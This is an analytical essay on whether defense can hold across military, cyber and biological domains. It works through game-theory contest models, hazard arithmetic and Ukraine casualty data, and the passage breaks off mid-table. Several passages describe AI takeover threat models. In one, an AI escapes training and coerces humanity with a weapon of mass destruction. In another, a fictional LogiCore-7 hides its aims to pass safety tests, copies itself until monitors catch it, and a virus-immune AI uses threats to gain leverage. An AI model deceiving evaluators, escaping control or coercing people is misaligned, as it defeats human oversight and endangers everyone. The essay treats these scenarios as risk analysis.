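War deaths are a particularly poor measure because they depend on how long governments are willing to keep fighting. Defense had the advantage in the First World War, yet millions of people died. Losses from hacking can also mislead, since people put valuable things online only if they think they can protect them. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, gave defenders a large advantage by letting strangers exchange secrets over an open network. Without it, people would do much less banking online, but thieves might not steal a larger share of the money that is online.

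The record is also subject to a selection effect. Only a civilization that survived can study 600 years of its own statistics, so such a record could never include the collapse that people fear.

Even without that problem, a long quiet period is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose a catastrophe that has not happened yet has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through 80 years without it would be 67 percent, and people who did might well conclude that they were safe. The chance of getting through 200 years would be only 37 percent.

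The argument from adaptation is more convincing than the statistics. It is a good reason to distrust any forecast in which attackers improve and defenders carry on as before. But defenders need time and an affordable way to adapt, and they usually learn from attacks they have survived. Banks face constant hacking attempts and can learn from each one that succeeds, but a country whose first engineered epidemic killed most of its people would not have that chance.

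### What "AI favors offense" can mean

Hendrycks and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the optimists, under the heading "AI Is Often Offense Dominant." They argue that in biology, a pathogen can copy itself and spread while researchers are still looking for a cure, and that an attacker with AI can search critical infrastructure for flaws in old software that operators can't fix quickly.

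They give reasons for this view but don't estimate what attack and defense would cost, and two cases are too few to support a conclusion about AI in general. They also make an exception for software that receives frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser. This exception fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders win in the long run if they can close the flaws they find. The two papers therefore disagree less about software than they seem to, and whether the software is kept up to date matters more than both sides' use of AI.

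Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the same argument that technologies that favor defense should spread widely, and that those that favor offense and could cause a catastrophe should not. This rule is easier to apply to a vaccine or a pathogen than to a general-purpose AI model, because a model that repairs browsers and helps design pathogens would belong in both groups.

The claim that AI favors offense is meaningful if it describes a change in a particular ratio. Suppose a group could start an epidemic for $1 million and the government could prevent it for $3 million. If AI cuts the group's cost to $100,000 and the government's to $1 million, the ratio of offensive to defensive cost moves from 1:3 to 1:10. AI has then favored offense, even though it has also made defense cheaper.

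The same AI could have the opposite effect on the border province, where the invader needed $30 billion to overcome $10 billion of defenses. If it cuts the invader's cost to $20 billion and the defender's to $5 billion, the balance moves from 3:1 to 4:1 in the defender's favor. An average of the two changes would not help people guard the border or prepare for an epidemic.

A shift toward offense does not necessarily give offense the advantage. If the balance at the border fell from 3:1 to 2:1, an invader would still have to spend twice as much as the defender. The danger can also grow without a shift in the balance. If AI cut the cost of starting an epidemic from $1 million to $100,000 and made prevention ten times cheaper too, the balance would remain 1:3, but many more groups could afford to start one.

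A testable claim would need to be about as specific as this: over the next three years, AI will make it cheaper for criminals to shut down hospitals, and hospitals will not be able to replace their old equipment fast enough to keep up. That could be true even if AI makes browsers safer and borders harder to cross.

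## The argument that the weakest domain decides

Suppose AI does make hospitals easier to shut down and borders harder to cross. A country then has one balance that has got worse and another that has improved. One view is that the improvement at the border hardly matters, because a country is only as safe as its worst-defended domain. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. A successful attack in one domain can end the plural order.
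2. Attackers can choose the domain.
3. Where offense has the advantage, some attacker will eventually try and succeed.
4. Defense elsewhere does not lower the chance of success there.

An engineered virus could ruin a mountain country even if its army can hold the passes against invaders, because the army can't stop a virus. A group that wants to ruin the country can therefore choose a virus over an invasion, and sooner or later some group will succeed. If the same is true of the world as a whole, a lasting plural order needs defense to have the advantage in every domain.

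The argument needs all four premises. A weak domain does not threaten the order if states can survive the worst attack in it, if the people who want to attack lack the means to do so there, if nobody ever tries, or if defenses in other domains would stop the attack anyway.

The "eventually" in the third premise also depends on how the hazard of an attack changes over time. The hazard is the chance per year that the attack happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard of a ruinous attack stays at 2 percent, the attack is almost certain to happen eventually. But if the hazard starts at 2 percent and falls smoothly, halving every ten years as defenses improve, the chance that the attack ever happens is only about one in four. We can't infer from an offensive advantage today whether the hazard will stay constant or fall.

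### Where the argument comes from

Otto and SammyDMartin give the shortest version of this argument, which they call the single domain theorem. If winning in one domain is enough for a takeover, an attacker that can win there defeats the entire defense. Their example is an AI system that escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. The AI then fires the weapon once and threatens to fire it again unless humanity obeys.

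Otto and SammyDMartin don't prove the theorem, but it hardly needs a proof, because the condition that winning in one domain is "sufficient for takeover" already contains the first premise. The dispute is over whether any domain meets that condition. They think the ability to make an incredibly deadly bioweapon plausibly does. Such a weapon would suit a human conqueror poorly, since a plague leaves little to govern, but an AI system would not be at risk of infection.

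They contrast the theorem with the Swiss cheese model of safety, in which several imperfect layers of defense cover one another's holes. They illustrate the model with a fictional logistics AI called LogiCore-7, which hides its real aims well enough to pass its safety tests, then starts planting copies of itself in connected systems. Network monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic to warehouse equipment, and other monitors detect excessive use of computing power. Human operators cut the AI off before it can do more.

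The layers work because LogiCore-7 has to get past all of them. If three layers each stop 75 percent of attacks, and their failures are independent, fewer than 2 percent get through. When the domains are separate, an attacker has to get past the defenses in only one. A terrorist group that releases a virus doesn't have to get past the network monitors or the army. If a country has to hold three domains and has an independent 75 percent chance of holding each, it has a 58 percent chance of losing at least one.

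The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for something like the third premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because building them takes rare materials and a lot of money. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, some glass and an electric current.

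Few people would want to destroy a city, but it would take only a few to do it. If one adult in ten million were willing, there would be about 600 such people in the world. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely.

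Bostrom is concerned with the survival of civilization, not of many independent powers. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 percent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. A system of independent powers might survive either event, but it might not survive the creation of a world authority to prevent them. An authority strong enough to stop everyone from using a black ball could probably impose its will on every state.

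Steven Byrnes raised a similar worry about AI in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Byrnes is pessimistic that careful developers with well-behaved systems could protect everyone from a dangerous system that somebody else let loose. If he is right, it isn't enough for most AI systems to be on the defenders' side.

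### Holding every front

Even a country with the advantage in every domain may not be safe. Suppose a defender has to hold several fronts and has a 3:1 edge on each, meaning that an attacker must spend $3 for every $1 of defense to have an even chance. If the defender spends d on a front and the attacker spends a, one simple formula for the defender's chance of holding it is:

P = 3d / (3d + a)

If both sides spend the same amount on a front, the defender holds it 75 percent of the time. With three such fronts and independent outcomes, the defender holds all of them 42 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). With ten, it holds all of them about 6 percent of the time.

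Under the weakest-link rule from Hirshleifer's island, the defender's security would be 75 percent in all these cases, since no front is weaker than the rest. That is correct if the attacker can make only one attempt, but it overstates the defender's security if the attacker can try every front. With equal spending, the defender would need an edge of 9:1 to hold a single front 90 percent of the time. To hold every front that often, it would need an edge of about 28:1 on each of three fronts, or about 94:1 on each of ten.

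In practice the two sides needn't spend the same amount. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a game in which each side chooses how much to spend. The attacker wins if it breaks through on any front, so the defender has to hold them all. Neither side recovers what it spends, so each side's expected payoff is the value of winning times its chance of winning, minus its spending.

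Suppose holding every front is worth $200 million to the defender, breaking through is worth $40 million to the attacker, and neither has a built-in advantage. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its plan alone, both spread their money evenly across the fronts. The defender has five times as much at stake, so it spends five times as much as the attacker and has a five-in-six chance of holding each front. The table shows what happens as the number of fronts grows.

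| Fronts | Chance of holding them all | Defender's spending | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | $28 million | $139 million |
| 2 | 69% | $46 million | $93 million |
| 3 | 58% | $58 million | $58 million |
| 4 | 48% | $64 million | $32 million |
| 5 | 40% | $67 million | $13 million |
| 6 | 33% | $67 million | $0 |

With six fronts, the defender pays $67 million for a one-in-three chance of keeping something worth $200 million, so it gains nothing on average by fighting. With more than six, it still gains nothing on average and sometimes surrenders without spending anything; with eleven, it surrenders half the time.

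Clark and Konrad show that the defender's payoff is zero if there are enough fronts, even when defense has an advantage on each. If the defender in the example has a 3:1 edge on every front, its payoff reaches zero at 16 fronts instead of six. If it has the same edge but the two sides value winning equally, as two rival states might, its payoff reaches zero at four.

The four premises imply that defense must have the advantage in every domain, but the model suggests that even this may not be enough.

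How worrying that is depends on what counts as a front. A defender with three fronts, a 3:1 edge and five times as much at stake as the attacker holds all three 82 percent of the time. That may be tolerable if the fronts are military force, cyber conflict and biology. But if a government has to watch hundreds of laboratories that could produce a dangerous virus, biology alone has hundreds of fronts. A place should count as a front only if a single failure there would be decisive. Most of an electricity grid's thousands of substations would not count, because losing one would rarely be a disaster.

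### Attacking everywhere or attacking once

In Clark and Konrad's model, the attacker spends money on every front even though it needs only one success. The first dollar spent on a front raises the chance of success there by more than the tenth does, so many small attacks give the attacker a better chance than one large attack for the same money.

The strength of this argument depends on how much luck is involved. Kovenock and Roberson's *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (2010) compares two kinds of contest. In a lottery contest, which Clark and Konrad used, committing more force improves a side's chances but never guarantees a win. In an auction contest, the side that commits more force to a target is certain to win it. Real conflicts usually lie in between.

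In an auction contest, each side does worse if the other can predict its spending. If the attacker knew that every target had $10 million of protection, it would spend slightly more than $10 million on one of them. If the defender knew which target the attacker would choose and how much it would spend, it could match the attack there and spend nothing on the other targets. Both sides therefore act randomly. The attacker strikes at most one target, with a random amount of force, and the defender protects either all the targets or none.

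When the defender protects the targets, it gives them all the same random level of protection. A second attack therefore wastes money, because one attack is enough if protection is low, and a second of the same size would also fail if it is high.

With four targets and the same values as before, the attacker stays at home one time in five and otherwise attacks a single target. The defender's payoff is $200 million minus $40 million for each target, which leaves $40 million. A fifth target would reduce the payoff to zero, even though the attacker would still never attack more than one target. The defender has to pay for all of the attacker's options, just as a state that fears both tanks and viruses has to prepare for both, even if its enemy will only ever use one.

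### What students did with four boxes

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both kinds of contest on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each pair of students, the defender had to hold all four targets and the attacker had to win at least one. The instructions called the targets "boxes" and didn't mention attack or defense, so that the students' ideas about war would not influence how they played.

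In each round, both students divided tokens among the four boxes without seeing the other's choices. They lost every token they used. A successful defense was worth 200 tokens, and a successful attack was worth 40 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others. Half the students played the lottery version and half the auction version, for 40 rounds each. They met a new opponent every round and took turns attacking and defending. The experimenters paid them for four randomly chosen rounds, at 26 tokens to the dollar, plus $20 for taking part. The average student earned $25.

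The table shows how often attackers used each approach and how often they won.

| Contest and attacker's prize | Attacked exactly one box | Attacked none | Attacked all four | Attacker won (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 tokens | 44% | 10% | 24% | 51% (52%) |
| Lottery, 80 tokens | 46% | 5% | 32% | 68% (74%) |
| Auction, 40 tokens | 61% | 28% | 6% | 33% (40%) |
| Auction, 80 tokens | 70% | 11% | 12% | 68% (69%) |

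In the auction version, the attackers did roughly what the theory predicted. They attacked at most one box in 89 percent of rounds when the prize was 40 tokens and in 81 percent when it was 80. In the lottery version, the theory predicted that they would always attack all four boxes, but they did so in less than a third of rounds and more often put everything on one box.

Kovenock and colleagues think that people who need only one success naturally concentrate on one target, whether or not that is the best strategy. Doing so may have lowered the lottery players' earnings. With a prize of 40 tokens, and excluding players who spent far too much, attacks on a single box earned an average of 3.8 tokens, while attacks on all four earned 6.7. The difference almost disappeared when the big spenders were included, so the evidence that concentrating on one box was a mistake is fairly weak.

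The defenders behaved more as predicted. With the smaller prize, they protected all four boxes about 90 percent of the time in both versions. In the auction version with the larger prize, the theory predicted that they would protect nothing in 37.5 percent of rounds. The students, who had no training in game theory, did so in 30 percent.

Both sides also tended to spend more than the theory predicted, as people usually do in experiments of this kind. In the lottery version with the larger prize, defenders lost an average of 14 tokens per round, when in theory they should have broken even. Governments that fear a single failure may overspend in the same way, although an experiment with a few dollars at stake can't show that they do.

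The results support the idea that an attacker who can choose among targets will often concentrate on one. They don't show that attackers find the weakest target, because the four boxes were identical and the students couldn't see how well each was protected. The nearest theoretical result is in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2012), which considers an attacker that can see the defenses of two targets before making a single attack. If a different defender protects each target, the attacker should strike the weaker one, which gives each defender a reason to outspend the other. The premise that attackers find the weakest target therefore seems safest where weaknesses are easy to see, as in hacking, where an attacker can often test a network before breaking in.

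Waves of terrorist attacks are fairly rare, and the usual explanation is that terrorists lack the resources to attack all their targets all the time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest, based on the auction contest, that terrorists may also be holding back because one attack at a time is their best strategy. That would be one more reason not to take a quiet period as a sign that the defenses are working.

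### An attacker with two kinds of weapon

In these games the attacker chooses where to strike but always uses the same kind of force. Arce and colleagues also let the attacker choose its weapons. In their auction contest, a terrorist group can buy conventional force in any amount or use suicide attackers, who deliver more force for the money but come only in whole units. They note that chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are also all-or-nothing purchases. As of 2012, however, nobody had shown that such weapons were cheaper for terrorists than ordinary attacks, because the weapons were hard to obtain and intelligence services were more likely to notice them.

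Suppose there are four targets. Protecting them all is worth $400,000 to the government, and one successful attack is worth $40,000 to the group, so the group would never spend more than $40,000 on an attack. A dollar buys one unit of conventional force, while a suicide attack costs $30,000 and delivers 50,000 units. With conventional force alone, the group could hit a target with at most 40,000 units. By combining a suicide attack with $10,000 of conventional force, it could deliver 60,000 units for the same money.

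The chance that the group attacks rises from 40 percent to 60 percent, and the government's payoff falls from $240,000 to $160,000. Yet the group uses the special weapon in only half of its attacks, because it has to vary their size to remain unpredictable, and conventional force is cheaper for the small ones. Delivering 20,000 units, for example, costs $30,000 with a suicide attack but $20,000 with conventional force.

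If this carries over to domains, attackers will not always use the domain where offense is strongest. A group may keep planting ordinary bombs even if a virus would do more harm per dollar. The option of using the virus would still make the group more dangerous and its attacks more frequent.

The problem with carrying the model over is that it assumes the same protection works against both weapons. A guard who can stop a small conventional attack contributes just as much to stopping a suicide attack, but border fortifications do nothing against a virus. The model therefore supports part of the second premise, that attackers benefit from having a choice, but does not test the fourth.

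Arce and colleagues' closing advice also bears on the first premise. They point out that a terrorist attack can be decisive because of how people react to it. Most observers expected the Spanish government to win the 2004 election, but it lost three days after the Madrid train bombings, and many people blamed the bombings. They recommend that governments play down individual attacks and carry on with everyday life, so that a single success achieves less. But the Spanish state survived the Madrid attack, whereas an epidemic that killed half the population would be decisive however calmly people reacted.

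### What happens after an attack

These models all end when one side wins. A real attacker has to consider how the victim might respond, and that could make the third premise false. In the lottery contest with four fronts, success was worth $40 million to the attacker, and the defender held every front 48 percent of the time. If the defender could retaliate and make a successful attacker lose $30 million, success would be worth only $10 million. The attacker would spend less, and the defender would hold every front 82 percent of the time. If the expected loss were $40 million or more, the attacker would have no reason to attack. The threat of retaliation works only against an attacker that the defender can identify and that has something to lose.

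The models also leave out repair. In them, the defender gets the full prize if it holds every front and nothing if it loses one, so they assume the first premise. Arce and colleagues contrast this with models in which a network continues to run at reduced capacity after an attack. A country that lost a fifth of its electricity for a month would be worse off, but it would survive. If states can usually recover, an offensive advantage in one domain means repeated damage, but not necessarily the end of the order.

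A model in which the players meet only once can't show whether an attacker succeeds "eventually," as the third premise says. If the contest in which the defender held every front 82 percent of the time were repeated once a decade, the defender would have only a 38 percent chance of getting through five decades without a loss. But a defender that survived the first attack might learn enough to do better against the second, or catch the people responsible. Repetition makes the third premise more plausible if the odds stay the same, but less plausible if defenders learn more from each attempt than attackers do.

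Kovenock and Roberson mention two further gaps. Most such models have only two players, but a plural order has many. An attacker that defeats one country may still face ten others, so the loss of a single defender doesn't establish the first premise unless the attack spreads, as an epidemic might. The models also usually assume that each side knows the other's budget and what the other stands to gain. A real attacker may misjudge which domain is weakest, in which case the freedom to choose described in the second premise helps it less.

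The basic game builds in the fourth premise, since money that the defender spends on one front does nothing for the others. Kovenock and Roberson also describe spending that strengthens every front at once, such as a high-tech command center. A good intelligence service might have a similar effect, because it could uncover an invasion plan, a hacking campaign or a plot to release a virus. Such spending would also lower the chance of a successful attack in the weakest domain, which the fourth premise rules out.

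## Other ways to combine domains, for conquest and for destruction

The premise that a successful attack in one domain can end the plural order is more plausible for destruction than for conquest. One virus may be enough to ruin a country, but a government that wants to rule the country has to do all of three things: defeat the country's army, keep its own forces supplied and in contact, and get local police and officials to carry out its orders.

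One strong defense may therefore be enough to stop a conqueror. If the mountain country holds its passes, an enemy that has shut down the country's power grid still can't collect taxes there. But the strong defense has to be in a domain the conqueror can't avoid. A country with excellent vaccine factories and no army would be easy to occupy, because the invader could send troops instead of using a virus.

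The weakest-link rule suits destruction, and something closer to the best-shot rule suits conquest if we count only the domains in which a conqueror has to win. The exception is an attacker that rules by threatening to destroy. The AI system that Otto and SammyDMartin imagine, armed with a weapon of mass destruction, would need only one success, but it would rule only until someone disabled the weapon or called its bluff.

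### One model with both structures

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, combine both structures in a single auction contest, where the larger force at each target always wins it. Each target belongs either to a weakest-link network, which the attacker breaks by winning any one target, or to a best-shot network, which the attacker breaks only by winning every target. The attacker wins the whole contest by breaking one network of either kind.

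A defender's exposure measures how open it is to attack. Each target in a weakest-link network, where every target has to work, adds 1 to the exposure. A best-shot network of n targets, where one survivor is enough, adds 1/n in total. For example, a supply system with six weakest-link targets and two best-shot networks of five targets each has an exposure of 6.4, and the ten best-shot targets account for 0.4 of that.

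If the defender has enough at stake, its payoff is:

Defender's payoff = value of holding on − exposure × value of success to the attacker

If the formula gives a negative number, the payoff is zero.

Suppose again that holding on is worth $200 million to the defender and success is worth $40 million to the attacker. Suppose also that the attacker can destroy the order by winning in biology alone, but conquest requires winning in both the military and cyber domains. Biology adds 1 to the exposure and conquest adds 1/2. The table compares this mixed case with the two extremes.

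| What the attacker has to do | Exposure | Chance of an attack | Chance that the order survives | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in any one of three domains | 3 | 60% | 70% | $80 million |
| Win in biology, or in both of the others | 1.5 | 30% | 85% | $140 million |
| Win in all three | 0.33 | 7% | 97% | $187 million |

Conquest adds so little because the defender protects only one of the two domains, chosen at random. The attacker doesn't know which one, so it has to pay for both, spending $2 to overcome each dollar of defense. In a weakest-link network, by contrast, the defender has to pay to protect every target, while the attacker strikes only one. Real governments wouldn't decide at random whether to have an army, so the exact figures shouldn't be taken literally.

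In the mixed case, the attacker tries to destroy the order 20 percent of the time, tries to conquer it 10 percent of the time, and otherwise does not attack. It never tries both at once, unlike the attacker in Clark and Konrad's model, which spends on every front. If conquest also required a victory in a third domain, the defender's payoff would rise from $140 million to $147 million. Further obstacles to conquest could not raise the payoff above $160 million while biology remained a way to destroy the order. A second way to destroy the order would cut the payoff to $100 million.

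Kovenock and Roberson also point out that swapping the players' roles gives a contest where the attacker has to break every network and the defender has to save only one. This roughly models an attempt to conquer a world of independent countries. Suppose each country falls if it loses in any one of three domains. One such country has a payoff of $80 million, as in the first row of the table. If the conqueror has to defeat all ten of a group of such countries for the same $40 million prize, and the ten defend jointly, their joint payoff is $188 million.

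A world with many powers is therefore hard to conquer, even if each power is weak in some domain. But real powers don't share a budget, and some may leave the fighting to others. An attacker using a contagious virus also doesn't have to defeat ten countries separately, because the virus can spread between them.

### Averaging the balances

The Course Correct uses a simpler method, the geometric mean. In its story, Countryland has a compound balance of 3:1 with Nationplace but 1:50 with Stateground, which has a secret stock of biological weapons. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives √(3 × 0.02), which is about 0.245, or roughly 1:4. The essay averages two rivalries, but the same calculation could combine two domains.

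The geometric mean has one clear advantage over the ordinary average. It favors the same side by the same factor whether we write the balances as defense per unit of offense or as offense per unit of defense. The ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which favors defense. If we write the same balances as offense per unit of defense, they become 1/3 and 50, and their average is about 25, which strongly favors offense.

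Its disadvantage is that strength in one place can cancel any weakness in another. If the balance with Nationplace were 50:1, it would cancel the 1:50 balance elsewhere and make the overall balance 1:1. The weakest-link rule gives 1:50 whether the balance with Nationplace is 3:1, 50:1 or better.

Suppose both sides spend the same amount in each of two domains, the outcomes are independent, and a balance of r:1 gives the defender a chance of r/(r + 1) of holding. With balances of 1:50 and 3:1, an attacker that needs to win in only one domain succeeds 98.5 percent of the time, while one that needs to win in both succeeds 24.5 percent of the time. An overall balance of 1:4 would imply 80 percent, which is wrong for both attackers. Raising the 3:1 balance to 50:1 only lowers the chance of winning in at least one domain to 98.1 percent, but it cuts the chance of winning in both to 1.9 percent.

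An average is a defensible index of many small conflicts, none of them fatal. A government that fights smugglers, burglars and fraudsters may want to know whether defense is getting cheaper overall, and an average weighted by spending would show this. There is also a case for averaging chances of success, though not cost ratios, when an attacker has to succeed in every domain. Its overall chance is then the product of its chances in each domain, so halving one offsets doubling another.

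The Course Correct presents the geometric mean only as a possibility and calls the right rule an open question. It also suggests weighting each conflict by how much harm it would do, or watching for any single conflict in which offense passes some threshold, because a rogue AI could exploit that conflict. The threshold approach is close to the weakest-link rule.

### A formula that connects the rules

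These rules are all special cases of one formula. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use it to study shared goods such as Hirshleifer's dikes. With weights that add up to one, it is:

X = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Each x is the balance in one domain, each w is that domain's weight, and X is the overall balance. The number ρ (rho) sets how well strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula, because the ease of substituting one thing for another is the same at every level. The table applies the formula to a balance of 1:50 in biology and a stronger balance elsewhere, with equal weights.

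| ρ | Overall balance with 3:1 elsewhere | Overall balance with 50:1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Toward −∞ (weakest-link rule) | 1:50 | 1:50 |
| −1 | 1:25 | 1:25 |
| Toward 0 (geometric mean) | 1:4 | 1:1 |
| 1 (ordinary average) | 1.5:1 | 25:1 |
| Toward +∞ (best-shot rule) | 3:1 | 50:1 |

Whether ρ is negative matters most, because any negative value means that weakness in one domain limits the overall balance, however strong defense is elsewhere. If ρ is −1 and biology is at 1:50, even a perfect defense elsewhere can't lift the overall balance above 1:25, while improving biology to 1:25 lifts it to about 1:13. When ρ is zero or positive, there is no such limit, and enough strength in one domain can make up for any weakness in another. The exception is that when ρ is zero, nothing can make up for a domain with no defense at all.

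It is hard to see how anyone could measure ρ for national security. No single value would suit both ways the plural order could end, because destruction calls for a strongly negative value and conquest for a positive one. The formula is still useful for stating disagreements. For example, someone who believes that a strong enough army can fully make up for poor biological defenses is claiming that ρ is not negative.

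Attackers can switch methods, which is one reason to expect a negative value for destruction. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares attackers to people who buy oil. If the price rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can use $150 worth of vegetable oil instead will pay only $150. Likewise, if a group could ruin a country with a virus for $1 million or by another method for $1.5 million, doubling the cost of the virus would raise the cost of ruining the country by only 50%, to $1.5 million. The more easily attackers can switch methods, the less defenders can substitute one defense for another.

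The rule also affects how much independent powers will contribute to a shared defense. Suppose an accident in any country's laboratories could start an epidemic everywhere, so that the whole world is only as protected as the least secure laboratory allows. No country then gains by being more careful than the least careful one. Cornes and Hartley show that under the weakest-link rule, any common level of effort can persist, from zero up to the level that the least keen participant would choose. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the highest of these levels, which is best for everyone, but Cornes and Hartley report that experiments have not supported him. The countries might therefore all stay careless even though each would prefer that they all took more care.

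### Adding up the hazards

These rules all combine cost ratios, which don't account for how often anyone attacks. To estimate how long a plural order is likely to last, we can instead add up the hazard rates of a fatal attack in each domain.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance per year of an attack that ends the order is 0.1 percent in the military domain, 0.1 percent in the cyber domain and 2 percent in the biological domain. The order must survive all three hazards, so its chance of lasting a year is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.98, or about 97.8 percent. If the hazards stay the same for a century, its chance of lasting that long is 0.978 to the hundredth power, or about 11 percent.

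Perfect military and cyber defenses would raise this only to 13 percent, because almost all the danger comes from biology. Halving the biological hazard would raise it to 30 percent. With these figures, the additive rule leads to nearly the same priority as the weakest-link rule, which is to work on the worst domain first.

The advice changes when the domains have similar hazards. The second column of figures in this table assumes a hazard of 0.7 percent in each domain, which keeps the total about the same as before.

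| Change | Survival over a century if biology dominates | Survival over a century if the hazards are equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 12% |
| Perfect military defense | 12% | 25% |
| Perfect military and cyber defense | 13% | 50% |
| Biological hazard halved | 30% | 17% |

When the three domains are equally hazardous, the weakest-link rule puts the chance of survival at 50 percent instead of 12 percent, because it counts only one of the three dangers. It also implies that perfect military defense would not improve the chance of survival, because the other two domains would be as dangerous as before. Perfect military defense would actually double that chance.

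The domain with the worst cost ratio doesn't always have the largest hazard, because hazard depends on how often people attempt an attack as well as how often they succeed. If someone attempts a fatal biological attack once every thousand years and almost always succeeds, the hazard is about 0.1 percent per year. If someone attempts a war of conquest every ten years and succeeds one time in 20, the hazard is 0.5 percent per year, even though defense has a large advantage in each war.

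This calculation assumes that an improvement in one domain leaves the hazards in the others unchanged. But an attacker blocked in one domain might turn to another, which would make the benefit smaller than the table shows.

### Layers and routes

We should add hazards only for separate routes, meaning different ways of ending the order. Within a single route, defenses can form layers, as in the Swiss cheese model, and an attacker's chance of getting through them all is the product of its chances of passing each one.

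A single attack often passes through several domains. Suppose that one group a year tries to end the order with an engineered virus. It has to steal the design from a protected computer, which works 20 percent of the time, and then order the DNA without the supplier's screening catching it, which also works 20 percent of the time. The virus then has to spread too far for health authorities to contain, which happens half the time. Multiplying these invented chances gives a hazard of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2 percent per year, the same biological hazard as before.

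Better computer security can now achieve a lot. When cyberattacks were a separate route, perfect defense against them barely changed the order's chance of lasting a century. Here, if defenders halve the chance that a group can steal the design, they halve the biological hazard, and the order's chance of lasting a century rises from 11 to 30 percent. Strong computer security makes up for weak biological defense because the biological attack depends on the theft. It would not stop a group that could design the virus on its own.

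The AI attack that Otto and SammyDMartin present as a victory in a single domain also depends on a sequence of steps. They note that defenders could prevent it by interrupting that sequence, and could do so at several points, from the system's escape to the firing of the weapon.

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose one group in five is skilled enough to both steal the design and evade the screening, and the others can do neither. Each layer still lets through 20 percent of the groups, but the two together also let through 20 percent instead of 4 percent, so the hazard is 10 percent per year instead of 2 percent. Adding a third layer that the same groups could pass would not help.

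The same scheme covers both endings, conquest and destruction. Conquest is a route with many layers, several of them in different domains. There may be several routes to destruction, each with few layers. The total hazard is the sum of the hazards from all these routes, so strong defenses against conquest make the order last only if the routes to destruction are also well guarded.

### When influence comes in shares

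Another way to think about whether many powers can last is to ask how actors divide influence among themselves, regardless of domain. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) considered competition between people and AI systems that don't share their aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount. He means flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which its owner can use for many purposes.

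If the assumption is true, an actor with a tenth of the world's resources can keep about a tenth of the influence by copying whatever works for its rivals. Everyone could use an offensive advantage in a given domain, so it would not by itself let one actor overtake the rest, and this would favor a plural order.

Christiano stated the assumption to support an argument that uses Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total. Even there, a minority can't always keep its share. In Taylor's example, the players who choose the most popular action take the prize. Suppose 60 of 100 players secretly agree on one of 1,000 possible actions. Each of the other 40 has a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing it, so together they can expect less than 0.1 percent of the prize. Copying a strategy works only for those who can see it in time, and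 a majority that acts together can shut the others out.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai raised the related problem that people may be unable to copy an AI system's strategy if it is too complex or subtle for them to understand. He also thought the assumption made more sense as a goal than as a fact. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for arguments about AI, and agreed that a better name for the goal would help. He also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

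The assumption is weakest where destruction takes few resources, because total resources are no longer fixed. If an actor with 1 percent of the world's resources can release a virus that ruins everyone, the others can copy it only by releasing a virus too, which protects nobody. They can also threaten to release one, but such a threat works best for whoever has least to lose. An AI system that can't catch the disease could use the threat to demand far more than 1 percent of the world's resources from governments whose citizens are vulnerable to it.

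## The balance in military force

Defense currently has a large advantage against conventional conquest but almost none against a large nuclear attack, so a single ratio for military force would be misleading.

### Taking ground in Ukraine

Most of the recent evidence on conventional force comes from Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Russian Blood and Treasure* that about 1.4 million Russian soldiers and between 525,000 and 625,000 Ukrainian soldiers were killed, wounded or missing between February 2022 and June 2026. For much of the war Russia lost two or three soldiers for every Ukrainian, but in the first half of 2026 it probably lost nearly eight.

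Russia has more than three times as many people as Ukraine. When its losses were two or three times Ukraine's, it was losing a smaller share of its population, which helps explain how it could keep attacking for years at a disadvantage. At eight times Ukraine's losses, it loses a larger share. A NATO official quoted in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* put Russia's losses in 2026 at 455,000 soldiers and its new recruits at about 415,000.

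Trenches, mines and anti-tank obstacles slow the attackers, and drones watch a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometers wide. A breakthrough requires many tanks and soldiers in one place, but that makes them the easiest target. Russia therefore sends in groups of half a dozen soldiers or fewer, who sometimes slip between Ukrainian positions but rarely take much ground. According to Ukrainian military figures in the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, drones caused 32,739 of Russia's 46,230 losses in September 2026, or about 70 percent.

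The table shows how fast several offensives moved. The figures come from the same study, from CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine*, and from Defence Matters, a website that reproduces CSIS's numbers for the earlier battles.

| Offensive | Attacker | Meters per day |
|---|---|---|
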